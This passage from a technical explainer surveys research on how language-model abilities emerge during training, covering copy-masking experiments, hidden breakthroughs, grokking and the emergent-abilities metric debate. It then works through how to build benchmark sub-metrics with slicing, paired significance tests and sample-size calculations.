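The detailed results come from one pair of models with 1 billion parameters. The additional runs used other random seeds, different hardware and a different number format, and showed the same patterns. With 2.8 billion parameters and 52.4 billion training tokens, the HAPAX model averaged 25.2 percent on the abstractive tasks, against 23.0 for the ordinary model. With the answer kept out, the averages were 30.3 and 18.4 percent. On texts without copyable tokens at the two positions, the token-loss difference again rose gradually. These results are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Still, the models are small and were trained only briefly, and on some tasks neither could do much. For example, scores of 1.7 and 2.2 percent at translating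 Polish words provide very little evidence about whether an ability survived.

A gradual curve on a slice can also hide a small jump, because the score is a difference between two averages and single-token losses vary a lot. If their standard deviation is 3 nats, the score from 1,000 texts has a standard error of about 0.13 nats. Scoring the same texts at every checkpoint removes some of this noise from comparisons between checkpoints. A jump of 0.25 nats would probably be visible across many checkpoints, but one of 0.03 nats might not be.

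A sudden loss could also have hidden a sudden gain. The slice leaves out tokens that copying gets right but keeps those it gets wrong, such as the "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", and predictions of these tokens may have worsened as copying rose. The HAPAX model's results make this unlikely. It copied far less, so copying errors should have hidden less of any sudden gain, yet its curve was gradual too.

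A more serious limitation is that the masking rule requires an exact match. "National" with a space in front and "National" without one are different tokens, so training can still reward near-copying. Şahin and colleagues trained a stricter variant that also masks a pair if both its tokens resemble those of an earlier pair, which masked 52.5 percent of tokens. Random copying fell by 89 percent relative to the ordinary model. Average accuracy on abstractive tasks also fell, to 10.9 percent, or 12.8 with the answer kept out. The variant still named capitals about as well as the ordinary model (29.1 against 29.6 percent) and translated better. Its weaker results elsewhere could mean that near-copies help models learn abstractive tasks, or only that it had lost more than half of its training signal. The random-masking control was not run at that masking rate, so the experiment does not show which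 explanation is right.

Neither rule affects every mechanism that resembles induction. The concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues identified also formed under HAPAX. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters sort sentences under invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". In the middle layers, about twenty heads store the class of each example sentence at the position of its label. About ninety later heads compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the matching label. Gao and Gao describe these later heads as induction heads that match classes instead of tokens. Copying the label is part of the ability in such tasks, which may be another reason the HAPAX model did so badly at classification.

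There is good evidence that verbatim copying produces the jump in the token-loss difference in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and that these models can learn many abstractive tasks without relying on verbatim copying. The evidence does not rule out a role for weak or approximate forms of induction, and it covers only short prompts with simple answers.

### A longer delay in a larger model

In a larger model trained on far more text, another ability developed long after copying. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave models made-up words whose endings the prompt defines. For example, "big" might add "-or", "one" might add "-um" and "many" might add "-nak". The prompt shows that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", and the model has to convert "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending from the nearest example gives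 "wug-or-um".

Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to different parts of the prompt to see which part most influenced the choice between these answers. Early in the training of OLMo-2-7B, the nearest example had the most influence. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested word ("many") became more influential. The model did better than chance at choosing the correct form from four options only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it began to write the form without being given options at about 3.6 trillion. The way the model used the prompt was therefore changing for hundreds of billions of tokens while its accuracy had not yet risen above chance.

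This order changed when Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model directly on the task. The shift in influence then came with the rise in accuracy or after it. Suppressing copying did not create the missing ability. In a model with 360 million parameters, Yang and colleagues penalised ten heads that favoured the copied answer until the heads' attention to the nearest example's ending was almost zero, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Models did learn to write it from synthetic documents containing definitions of endings, followed by questions with those endings as answers.

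## Can a smooth total hide sudden changes?

In the token-loss difference, one sudden change hid several gradual ones. The reverse happens when a model learns many skills at different times, each in a breakthrough, meaning a short stretch of training in which performance on that skill changes abruptly. Suppose a skill affects 1 percent of tokens, and the loss on those tokens falls by 2 nats within a few hundred steps. The average loss then falls by only 0.02 nats. If hundreds of these breakthroughs happen one after another, the average declines steadily, just as it would if every token improved slowly.

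In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a task in which a smooth total hides sudden changes. Each input contains 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. Every subtask has its own fixed set of three bits, and the network must predict whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Some subtasks appear far more often than others. The loss on each subtask stays on a plateau and then drops, but the drops come at different times, so the overall loss falls smoothly.

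### Skills learned in order of frequency

The overall loss on this task follows a power law, which means that multiplying the amount of training by some factor always divides the remaining loss by a corresponding factor. The average loss of language models also falls roughly as a power law as they grow. Michaud and colleagues explain this with three assumptions:

1. A model has to learn many separate skills and facts, and it has either learned each one or not.
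2. It learns the most useful ones first. If each saves the same loss whenever a prediction needs it, the most useful are the most frequently needed.
3. The frequencies follow a power law.

Suppose each prediction depends on a single skill, and skill k is the relevant one with probability

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A prediction costs b nats before the model learns the skill and a nats afterwards. After the first n skills, the average loss is

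Lₙ = a + (b − a) Σₖ₍ₖ>ₙ₎ pₖ ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The loss that remains above the floor a is therefore itself a power law in n, although every skill arrives all at once.

Suppose α = 1, b = 1 and a = 0. The most common skill then matters for 61 percent of predictions, the second for 15 percent and the tenth for 0.6 percent. Michaud and colleagues suggest that learning time may be inversely proportional to frequency. If the first skill takes 1,000 steps to learn, the nth is then learned at step 1,000 × n².

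| Skills learned | Training steps | Loss left (nats) | Share of it that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.392 | 39% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.058 | 9% |
| 20 | 400,000 | 0.030 | 5% |
| 100 | 10,000,000 | 0.006 | 1% |

The first few steps would be visible in the total, but later ones would be too small to see. When the model learns the tenth skill, the loss on the predictions that need it falls from 1 nat to zero, while the total falls by 0.006 nats.

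Real language models fit this picture only partly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that the tokens in this second group depend on several skills. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any gradual curve can be explained as the sum of enough small steps. They say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and accept that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise.

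*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts well how fast loss falls as models get larger, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, in which skills develop one after another like falling dominoes, seems to match published results on training steps better. Both theories produce a smooth total, as would a theory without discrete skills, so we cannot tell from the total's shape which theory is right.

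### Searching for hidden breakthroughs with POLCA

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for breakthroughs without choosing the skills in advance. Separate loss curves for each token are not enough if one token depends on several skills. They therefore also divided each token's loss by direction in weight space. The weights are the model's internal numbers, and a direction is a fixed way of changing many of them together, such as raising one while lowering another by half as much. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), has four steps:

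1. **Choose directions.** At regular intervals in training, find the direction in which the average loss curves most strongly, leaving out directions already chosen. Discard any direction along which the model's movement raised the average loss over the whole run.
2. **Attribute the changes in loss.** For each token x and direction b, multiply the slope of the token's loss along b by the distance the weights moved along b between two checkpoints. Then add a correction for curvature:

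   change(x, b) ≈ ⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩ + correction

Here θₜ stands for the weights at checkpoint t, ∇L for the slope of the loss, and the angle brackets give the part along b.
3. **Cluster the curves.** Adding up these changes over time gives one curve per token and direction. For each direction, group tokens with similar curves, leaving out any whose curve rises overall or fits no group.
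4. **Flag hidden breakthroughs.** For each curve f, find the time t when it bends most by maximising [f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)] for a fixed interval Δ. A cluster counts as a hidden breakthrough if its average time falls after the total loss has levelled off.

Suppose movement along one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.30 nats while movement along another raises it by 0.28. The token's loss falls by only 0.02 nats, but POLCA records both changes.

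Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a small model that adds three-digit numbers, following 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums. Clustering the plain loss curves largely separated the digits by position, such as tens or hundreds, but not by whether they involved a carry. In the best cluster, 51.4 percent of the digits involved a carry, which is close to chance, since nearly half of random additions carry into the tens or hundreds. With POLCA, that share was 97.3 percent in the best cluster, which contained about three quarters of the relevant carries. After the total loss had levelled off at about step 1,000, 35.5 percent of the POLCA clusters had a breakthrough, compared with none of the plain-loss clusters.

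They also trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the curve for noun phrases that rename the preceding noun moved opposite to the curve for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Several clusters changed suddenly while their tokens' actual loss stayed smooth.

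### Could the method create the breakthroughs?

Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the arithmetic analysis with random directions to test whether the choice of directions matters. The share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs fell from 35.5 to 3.1 percent, so the clustering and the bend formula do not produce late breakthroughs from every projection. But the test does not rule out an effect of selecting for curvature, since directions in which the loss bends strongly may be more likely to yield curves with sharp bends. The share was still 30.4 percent when the researchers took the checkpoints in random order, but they selected those directions for curvature too.

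With the random directions, the best cluster still consisted of 90.2 percent carries, even though late breakthroughs had almost disappeared. POLCA's success at grouping the carries is therefore good evidence that they share a pattern of learning, but not that the model learned to carry suddenly.

Other choices also favour a positive result. The bend formula has no minimum size, so every curve has a "breakthrough", even if it bends only slightly. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings and the type of direction that worked best on the arithmetic task, and 97.3 percent is the best result among many clusters. A stronger test would form the clusters on half of the tokens and check the timing of the breakthroughs on the other half, across several training runs.

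A breakthrough along one direction is not necessarily a sudden gain in ability, because movement along other directions can offset it. The model may have reorganised how it makes a prediction while the prediction itself improved slowly. POLCA gives reason to look for sudden learning behind a smooth loss curve, but only a direct test of a skill can show that the model learned it suddenly.

### One drop made of two changes

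Even a visible drop in the total can combine separate breakthroughs. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In all the ordinary training runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

The loss curve showed a single drop, but two other measures showed that an internal structure formed first and a grammatical ability followed. The first measure was how closely the model's attention matched the grammatical links in a sentence, such as the link between a verb and its object. It jumped at the start of the drop and then levelled off. The second was accuracy on BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences in which the model should prefer the grammatical one. This accuracy began to rise sharply only after the attention pattern had formed, while the loss was still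 falling.

To test whether the ability depends on the structure, Chen and colleagues penalised attention to grammatically linked words throughout training. Neither breakthrough clearly appeared, and the model did not learn the more complex grammar. By contrast, suppressing copying in the HAPAX experiment left many abstractive skills intact. The attention penalty may not only remove the structure but also make it harder for the model to use information from the words that matter most for grammar, so the experiment supports the idea that the ability depends on the structure but does not fully prove it.

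The penalty also revealed a different drop in the loss at around step 6,000. This suggests that the model had another useful strategy, which normally competes with grammatical attention. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

### Steady progress behind a sudden score

An internal measure can also reveal gradual change behind a jump, as it did in a study of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but improves suddenly on new examples much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. After training on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, it soon got those pairs right, but its accuracy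 on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then rose to nearly 100 percent.

By examining the finished network, Nanda and colleagues worked out its method. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles, which wraps around just as remainders do. It does this at five different frequencies and combines the results. They then defined two measures:

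- Restricted loss keeps only the parts of the output at these five frequencies, to show how well the circle method would do alone.
- Excluded loss removes those parts and scores the training pairs, to show how well the network would do from memorised answers.

Until epoch 1,400, the network mostly memorised. From then until epoch 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses were flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the network gradually replaced memorised answers with the circle method. By epoch 9,400 it had largely built this general method, but the test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when a training penalty on large weights removed what remained of the memorised solution.

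Restricted loss would have been hard to use as a warning, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to identify the five frequencies. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes the same weakness in nearly all demonstrations that internal changes precede changes in behaviour. Researchers identify the signal after training and then look for it in the saved checkpoints.

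### All-or-nothing scoring

Even without a hidden mechanism, scoring can also turn a steady gain into a jump. This possibility is central to the debate over emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most reported cases come from the choice of metric.

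Suppose an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

accuracy = p^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p)

| Accuracy per token | Five-token answers fully correct | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

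Each row adds the same improvement per token, but most of the gain in fully correct answers comes in the last step. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.24 percent, as in the first row, has a 78 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. Wide gaps in size between models also make a jump look sharper. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so even a gradual rise between those two sizes would look abrupt.

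Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models seemed to jump as the models got larger, but when the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens, the models improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92 percent of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't show how often the same two metrics give smooth curves. Rescoring gives more direct evidence. The apparent jumps of Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

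The same problem may affect claims that a smooth loss hides a sudden change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that a tiny model trained to write one character at a time shifted abruptly from fragments to real words, with no matching change in the loss curve. A word counts as correct only if all its letters are right, so steady gains in per-letter accuracy could produce at least part of that shift.

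A jump that is an artefact of scoring can still matter to users. An accountant gains nothing from a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that whether a jump is a mirage depends partly on how the metric relates to mastery of the task. Exact-match accuracy shows when a model becomes useful, and accuracy per token shows whether that was predictable.

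### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some jumps remain under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve sharply once the average training loss fell below a certain level. The two breakthroughs that Chen and colleagues found in BERT also remained under continuous measures.

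More evidence comes from repeating the same training with different random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and data order. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that had learned addition were tested on longer numbers, and they fell into two groups instead of spreading evenly between success and failure. The groups remained when the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure. A smooth average over seeds can therefore also hide sudden changes. If 20 percent of runs succeed at one model size and 60 percent at the next, the average success rate rises from 20 to 60 percent, although no run is partly successful.

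A continuous metric can still be steep. For example, p^L is continuous in p, but it produces the apparent jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. The loss on the worst token is also a strict measure, because a single hard digit can determine it. These results rule out a simple cutoff as the whole explanation, but they do not prove that the underlying skill appeared abruptly.

The clearest case of a real threshold comes from an artificial task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. This refutes the claim that every emergent ability is a mirage, but it doesn't show how many reported abilities have such a threshold. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also concludes that continuous metrics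 smooth out some jumps but not others. All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the reported cases, and the rest need to be tested individually.

### Gains and losses that cancel

A plateau followed by a jump can also arise when a model improves on some questions while getting worse on others. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) evaluated 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks, including the 14,042 questions of MMLU. They scored each question by −(p − 1)², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct option, counting only the listed options. They then grouped the questions by difficulty.

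As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. Below a certain amount of training compute, the two trends roughly offset each other, so the total barely moved. The total then climbed once performance on easy questions began to rise again.

One MMLU question shows why a larger model might do worse. It asks which way heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the threshold gave an average probability of 0.29 to the answer that would be right without the "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct one. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse than one that guesses.

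Wu and Lo's definition of difficulty could produce part of the pattern. They ranked the questions by the average score of the models below the threshold, then plotted the results of those same models. Suppose the smallest models spread their probability evenly, and slightly larger ones make more confident guesses that they share because they learned from similar text. The ranking would then put questions where those guesses happen to be right in the easy group and the others in the hard group, so the two curves would separate even if no model had learned anything relevant. This does not easily explain why performance on easy questions later fell. Difficulty ratings from people, or a rule such as "contains a negation", would give a cleaner test.

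Wu and Lo also used the groups to forecast the jump. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two. On MMLU, this average predicted the jump, whereas an S-shaped curve fitted to the total did not. It was not a real prediction, because they had located the threshold from the full results and chosen the types of curve to suit the shapes they saw, but it does show that the groups contain information the total lacks.

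### Telling the cases apart

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone calls a jump emergent, including using a continuous score, separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from the prompts, and looking for internal measures that change before the score does. Smooth curves need similar checks, and each case in the table requires a different measurement.

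| True shape | Displayed shape | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Many skills arrive suddenly at different times | Smooth decline in average loss | Separate score for each skill at closely spaced checkpoints |
| Two breakthroughs close together | One steep drop | Separate measures of internal structure and ability |
| Each run succeeds or fails outright | Gradual rise in the average over runs | Results of individual runs |
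| Steady gain per token | Jump in exact-match accuracy | Accuracy or loss per token on the same outputs, with more test questions |
| Gradual growth of an internal mechanism | Jump in test score | Loss with only that mechanism kept, and with it removed |
| Gains on some questions, losses on others | Plateau, then a jump | Separate scores for groups defined without using the tested models' answers |
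| Real threshold, such as a minimum number of layers | Jump | Models just below and above the threshold, with several runs of each |

The spacing of the measurements limits all of these tests. If a skill develops over 2,000 training steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every 10,000, even a separate score for that skill will appear to jump. Dividing the score into smaller groups of questions can also mislead, because with fewer questions in each group, noise can look like a breakthrough. A sudden change is more credible if it spans several checkpoints and appears again in new runs and on questions that weren't used to find it.

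## How do you build a sub-metric that sets the easy mechanism aside?

Many of the slices described so far come from researchers investigating a score they already distrusted. An evaluator can also plan slices in advance to improve construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. In their review, only 53.4 percent of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark was valid in this sense, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

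### The procedure

Suppose a test has 400 questions about long documents, each with a short written answer. Its designers want to know whether a model can combine facts from different parts of a document. An evaluator can build a sub-metric for this ability in six steps:

1. State the target capability and what does not count as having it. Here, copying from a single sentence that shares words with the question does not count.
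2. List the mechanisms that could earn the score without the capability, such as word matching, general knowledge, or recall of published answers.
3. Run each mechanism alone as a baseline. A short program can do the word matching. A model that answers without the document shows what recall and general knowledge can achieve together.
4. Mark every item that at least one baseline can solve.
5. Score the marked and unmarked slices separately. The score on the unmarked slice is the sub-metric.
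6. Report both scores beside the total, with each slice's weight and the uncertainty of each score.

The first two steps take judgement. GSM8K's creators wanted its grade-school word problems to test reasoning. They saw that arithmetic slips could interfere, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues suggest that the benchmark itself accept an arithmetical expression as the answer and use software to evaluate it. When a test requires a skill it isn't meant to measure, such as following a strict output format, they advise testing that skill separately first.

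A single baseline run is a poor basis for marking items, because blind guessing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time. If the evaluator runs the baseline five times with reshuffled options and marks an item only after at least four correct answers, independent guesses produce a false mark 1.6 percent of the time. Language models' answers also vary from run to run when they are not guessing. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that when this variation is large, nobody can reliably single out individual questions as the source of the noise.

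Baselines miss items too. Human annotators agreed with 86 percent of the flags when the web search in Balepur and colleagues' *BenchMarker* toolkit marked a question as already online. But the published accuracy figures imply that the search found only about 56 percent of the questions that the annotators located online. A sub-metric built from the unflagged questions would therefore still include many that a model could answer from memory.

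Marking items that a model can solve also catches some that are easy but valid, including those where, as Balepur and colleagues found, the model infers the missing question from the answer options. It is therefore better to report the marked items separately than to delete them. It also helps to use a crude baseline, such as a word-matching program, because any question it answers can be solved by word matching alone. A strong model's correct answer is harder to interpret because the model may have reached it in any number of ways.

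Choosing items by the results of a model under test creates a different bias. Suppose two models each have an independent 50 percent chance of answering any item correctly, and the evaluator keeps only the items that the first model failed. The first model then scores zero and the second about 50 percent, although neither is better. If the first model answered the same items again, it would also score about 50 percent. The evaluator should therefore use baseline systems that are not in the comparison to choose the items, or at least collect new answers after choosing them.

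Mechanisms often overlap. Suppose word matching solves 200 of the 400 questions, a model without the document solves 150, and 90 questions belong to both groups. Together the two baselines solve 260. A redesign that prevented only word matching would leave 110 of those unsolved by either baseline, and one that prevented only answering without the document would leave 60. These add up to 170 instead of 260 because either mechanism is enough to solve the other 90. There is no single correct way to divide those 90 between the mechanisms, so an evaluator should report them separately.

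The weights in the final step matter because the total depends on the mix of items. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers about an image is better. These judges favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. In the original data, that preference was misleading for 32 percent of the pairs, and the judges were right more than 65 percent of the time. Raising the share of misleading pairs to 50 percent cut their accuracy to just above guessing. A judge that gets 90 percent of the easy pairs and 15 percent of the misleading ones right would show this pattern, scoring 66 percent on the original mix and 52.5 percent on the even one.

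### The 400 questions worked through

Two models take the test after the evaluator has marked the 260 questions that are open to an easy mechanism.

| Slice | Questions | Model 1 correct | Model 2 correct | Gain | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to an easy mechanism | 260 | 234 (90%) | 247 (95%) | 5 points | 13 of 27 questions (48%) |
| Target slice | 140 | 28 (20%) | 42 (30%) | 10 points | 14 of 27 questions (52%) |
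| All | 400 | 262 (65.5%) | 289 (72.25%) | 6.75 points | 27 questions |

Model 2 succeeds on 30 percent of the questions that require combining facts from different passages, though its total score could suggest a rate of nearly three quarters. The gain in the total is less misleading than the total itself, since about half of the gain comes from those questions.

Even Model 2's 30 percent may be too high if the baselines missed some easy questions. Suppose 20 of the 140 unmarked questions can also be solved by an easy mechanism, and Model 1 solves 18 of them and Model 2 solves 19. On the remaining 120, Model 1 solves 10 and Model 2 solves 23, so their scores are 8.3 and 19.2 percent. The gain only changes from 10 points to 10.8, but Model 1's score falls by more than half, from 20 percent. Imperfect marking therefore distorts the models' scores more than the gain between them when both do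 about equally well on the missed questions.

The gain in the target slice is also uncertain. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, its standard error is

√[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 140] = 0.051

or about 5 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 20.1 points, so the data are just about compatible with no improvement. The smaller gain on the easy slice does pass the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, because that slice has more questions and its scores vary less. It would be wrong to conclude that only the easy mechanism improved. The two gains differ by 5 points with a standard error of 5.6, which gives no good evidence that either is larger. The target slice's share of the total gain is just as uncertain, with a standard error of roughly 17 percentage points around the estimate of 52 percent.

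#### Why a paired test does better

The models answered the same 140 questions, and models tend to find the same questions hard. The calculation above is not right here because it assumes that each model answered a different set. McNemar's test, a paired test, takes the overlap into account by using only the questions on which the models disagree. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, questions that both models get right or both get wrong carry no information about which is better.

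Let b be the number of questions that only Model 2 solves and c the number that only Model 1 solves. With n questions, the standard error of the gain is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Here b − c must be 14, but b + c depends on how many questions both models solve. Suppose Model 2 solves 24 of the 28 questions that Model 1 solves, plus 18 others. Then b is 18 and c is 4, and the standard error is 3.2 points. The confidence interval runs from 3.6 to 16.4 points, which is good evidence of a real gain. If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 53 questions, and the paired test would be no more precise than the unpaired one.

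An evaluator needs the results for each question to do this. The totals of 65.5 and 72.25 percent, and even the two slice scores, don't show which questions the models' results differ on.

#### How many questions a firm answer needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a gain of δ:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V / δ²

V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one question. Setting z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain. For a gain of 10 points, δ is 0.10. If the models' successes are unrelated, V is 0.37, and the target slice needs about 290 questions. With the overlap in the paired example, V is 0.147, and the slice needs only about 116, so the existing 140 are enough. Detecting a gain of 5 points with the same amount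 of disagreement between the models would take about 485 questions in the slice. Since only 35 percent of the test's questions belong to the target slice, the whole test would then need almost 1,400.

Collecting several answers to each question can reduce this number. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, which makes it close in size to the target slice here. Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison on HumanEval with one answer per problem needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. The remaining noise comes from the choice of questions, which repeated answers cannot remove.

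Questions about the same document are not independent, which increases the standard error. If the 140 questions came from 35 documents and each model always solved all or none of a document's questions, the 140 questions would provide only as much information as 35 independent ones. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test.

Very small slices are almost useless for comparing models. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with about 26 test items in each of twelve languages, calculates that if two systems disagree on a quarter of the items in a language, their scores would need to differ by 34 points for the result to be reliable at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It therefore does not rank systems by language.

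Dividing a test into many slices also makes false findings more likely. If two models are equally good on 20 independent slices, the chance that at least one slice shows a "significant" difference at the 5 percent level is 64 percent. Correcting for the number of comparisons guards against this but requires more data. With ten slices, a simple correction raises the number of questions needed per slice from the example's 116 to about 196. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compares every pair among 37 models, correction raises the smallest effect detectable with 100 items from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Naming one or two slices before seeing any results requires less data. An analyst who explores should use half of the items to find a promising slice and the other half to test it.

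### Six ways to separate the mechanisms

You can use several kinds of evidence to decide what belongs in the target slice, or you can change the test or the model instead.

| Method | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on the text | A visible feature shows where the mechanism can work | Variants of the mechanism without that feature escape the rule |
| Contrast between two runs of the same model | Withholding part of the input shows which items need that part | The model may reconstruct what is missing, and results depend on the model and the cutoff |
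| Redesigned task | The new version blocks the easy route and changes nothing else | New items may be harder, ambiguous or open to another shortcut |
| Ablation inside the model | Researchers can find the components responsible, and these do nothing else | Other components take over, or the ablation damages other abilities |
| Statistical adjustment | The fitted formula describes the mechanism's effect, and the data include cases with more and less of it | Unmeasured cues remain, and the formula may not hold beyond the observed cases |
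| Unsupervised clustering | Items that depend on the same mechanism show similar patterns | Clusters may have no clear meaning and change with the settings |

A text rule is the easiest option to apply and the most transparent, and it does not depend on how a particular model behaves. However, a rule that excludes only exact matches leaves in tokens that a model can predict by copying from similar ones. Şahin and colleagues scored in-context learning once without tokens that exact copying could predict, and once without those that copying from similar tokens could predict either. Over the course of training, the model they trained with the stricter rule got worse on the first score but improved on the second. An evaluator who used only the exact rule would have concluded that this model was not learning to use context.

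Comparing two runs can find items that no simple text rule can identify. LongPPL compares predictions made with long and short context, and choices-only baselines withhold the question. Fang and colleagues checked their selection on a retrieval task where they knew which tokens contained the answer. The gain from long context alone separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6 percent accuracy. Also requiring tokens to be reasonably predictable raised this to 98.2 percent. Such a check is worth running wherever labelled data exist, although accuracy on a stock reply containing a number may not carry over to ordinary documents.

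Redesigning the task, as NoLiMa did by removing shared words, can block a mechanism that nobody could mark reliably. But each new version needs its own check for flaws. In the *BenchMarker* audit, 17 percent of items in the ten-option MMLU-Pro had implausible wrong options, compared with 7 percent in the original MMLU, and 22 percent had "wrong" options that were actually correct, compared with 10 percent. In one question about atomic numbers, the right answer was "zero", and an added option, "does not change", was marked wrong. Balepur and colleagues also asked three language models to repair badly written TruthfulQA questions. The share with two or more writing errors fell from 97 percent to between 64 and 68 percent, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error. These figures are approximate because the toolkit's judgements are imperfect.

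Ablation gives the most direct evidence that a model's score depends on a component, but it is impractical for routine scoring because it requires access to the model's internals and a new search for the relevant components in each model. The earlier experiments on induction heads also show that one mechanism is hard to remove cleanly, since many heads rank high on more than one measure and copying has at least two routes. Clustering methods such as POLCA are more useful for discovering slices than for scoring them. Once a cluster suggests a mechanism, an evaluator can write a rule for it and test the rule on new items.

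### Adjusting for answer length

On some tests, the easy mechanism can affect every item, so no subset of items is free of it. In AlpacaEval, a model responds to 805 instructions, and a language model judge compares each answer with a baseline model's. The summary metric is the win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, and a model can make any answer longer.

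Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They first fit a formula to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers model m) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

model = θₘ − θ_b

length = φ × tanh[(length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s]

instruction = (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50 percent. The model term represents the general advantage of model m over the baseline b. The length term measures how much a longer answer helps. In it, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh makes each further increase in length count for less. The instruction term accounts for the difficulty γₓ of instruction x. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities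 over all instructions.

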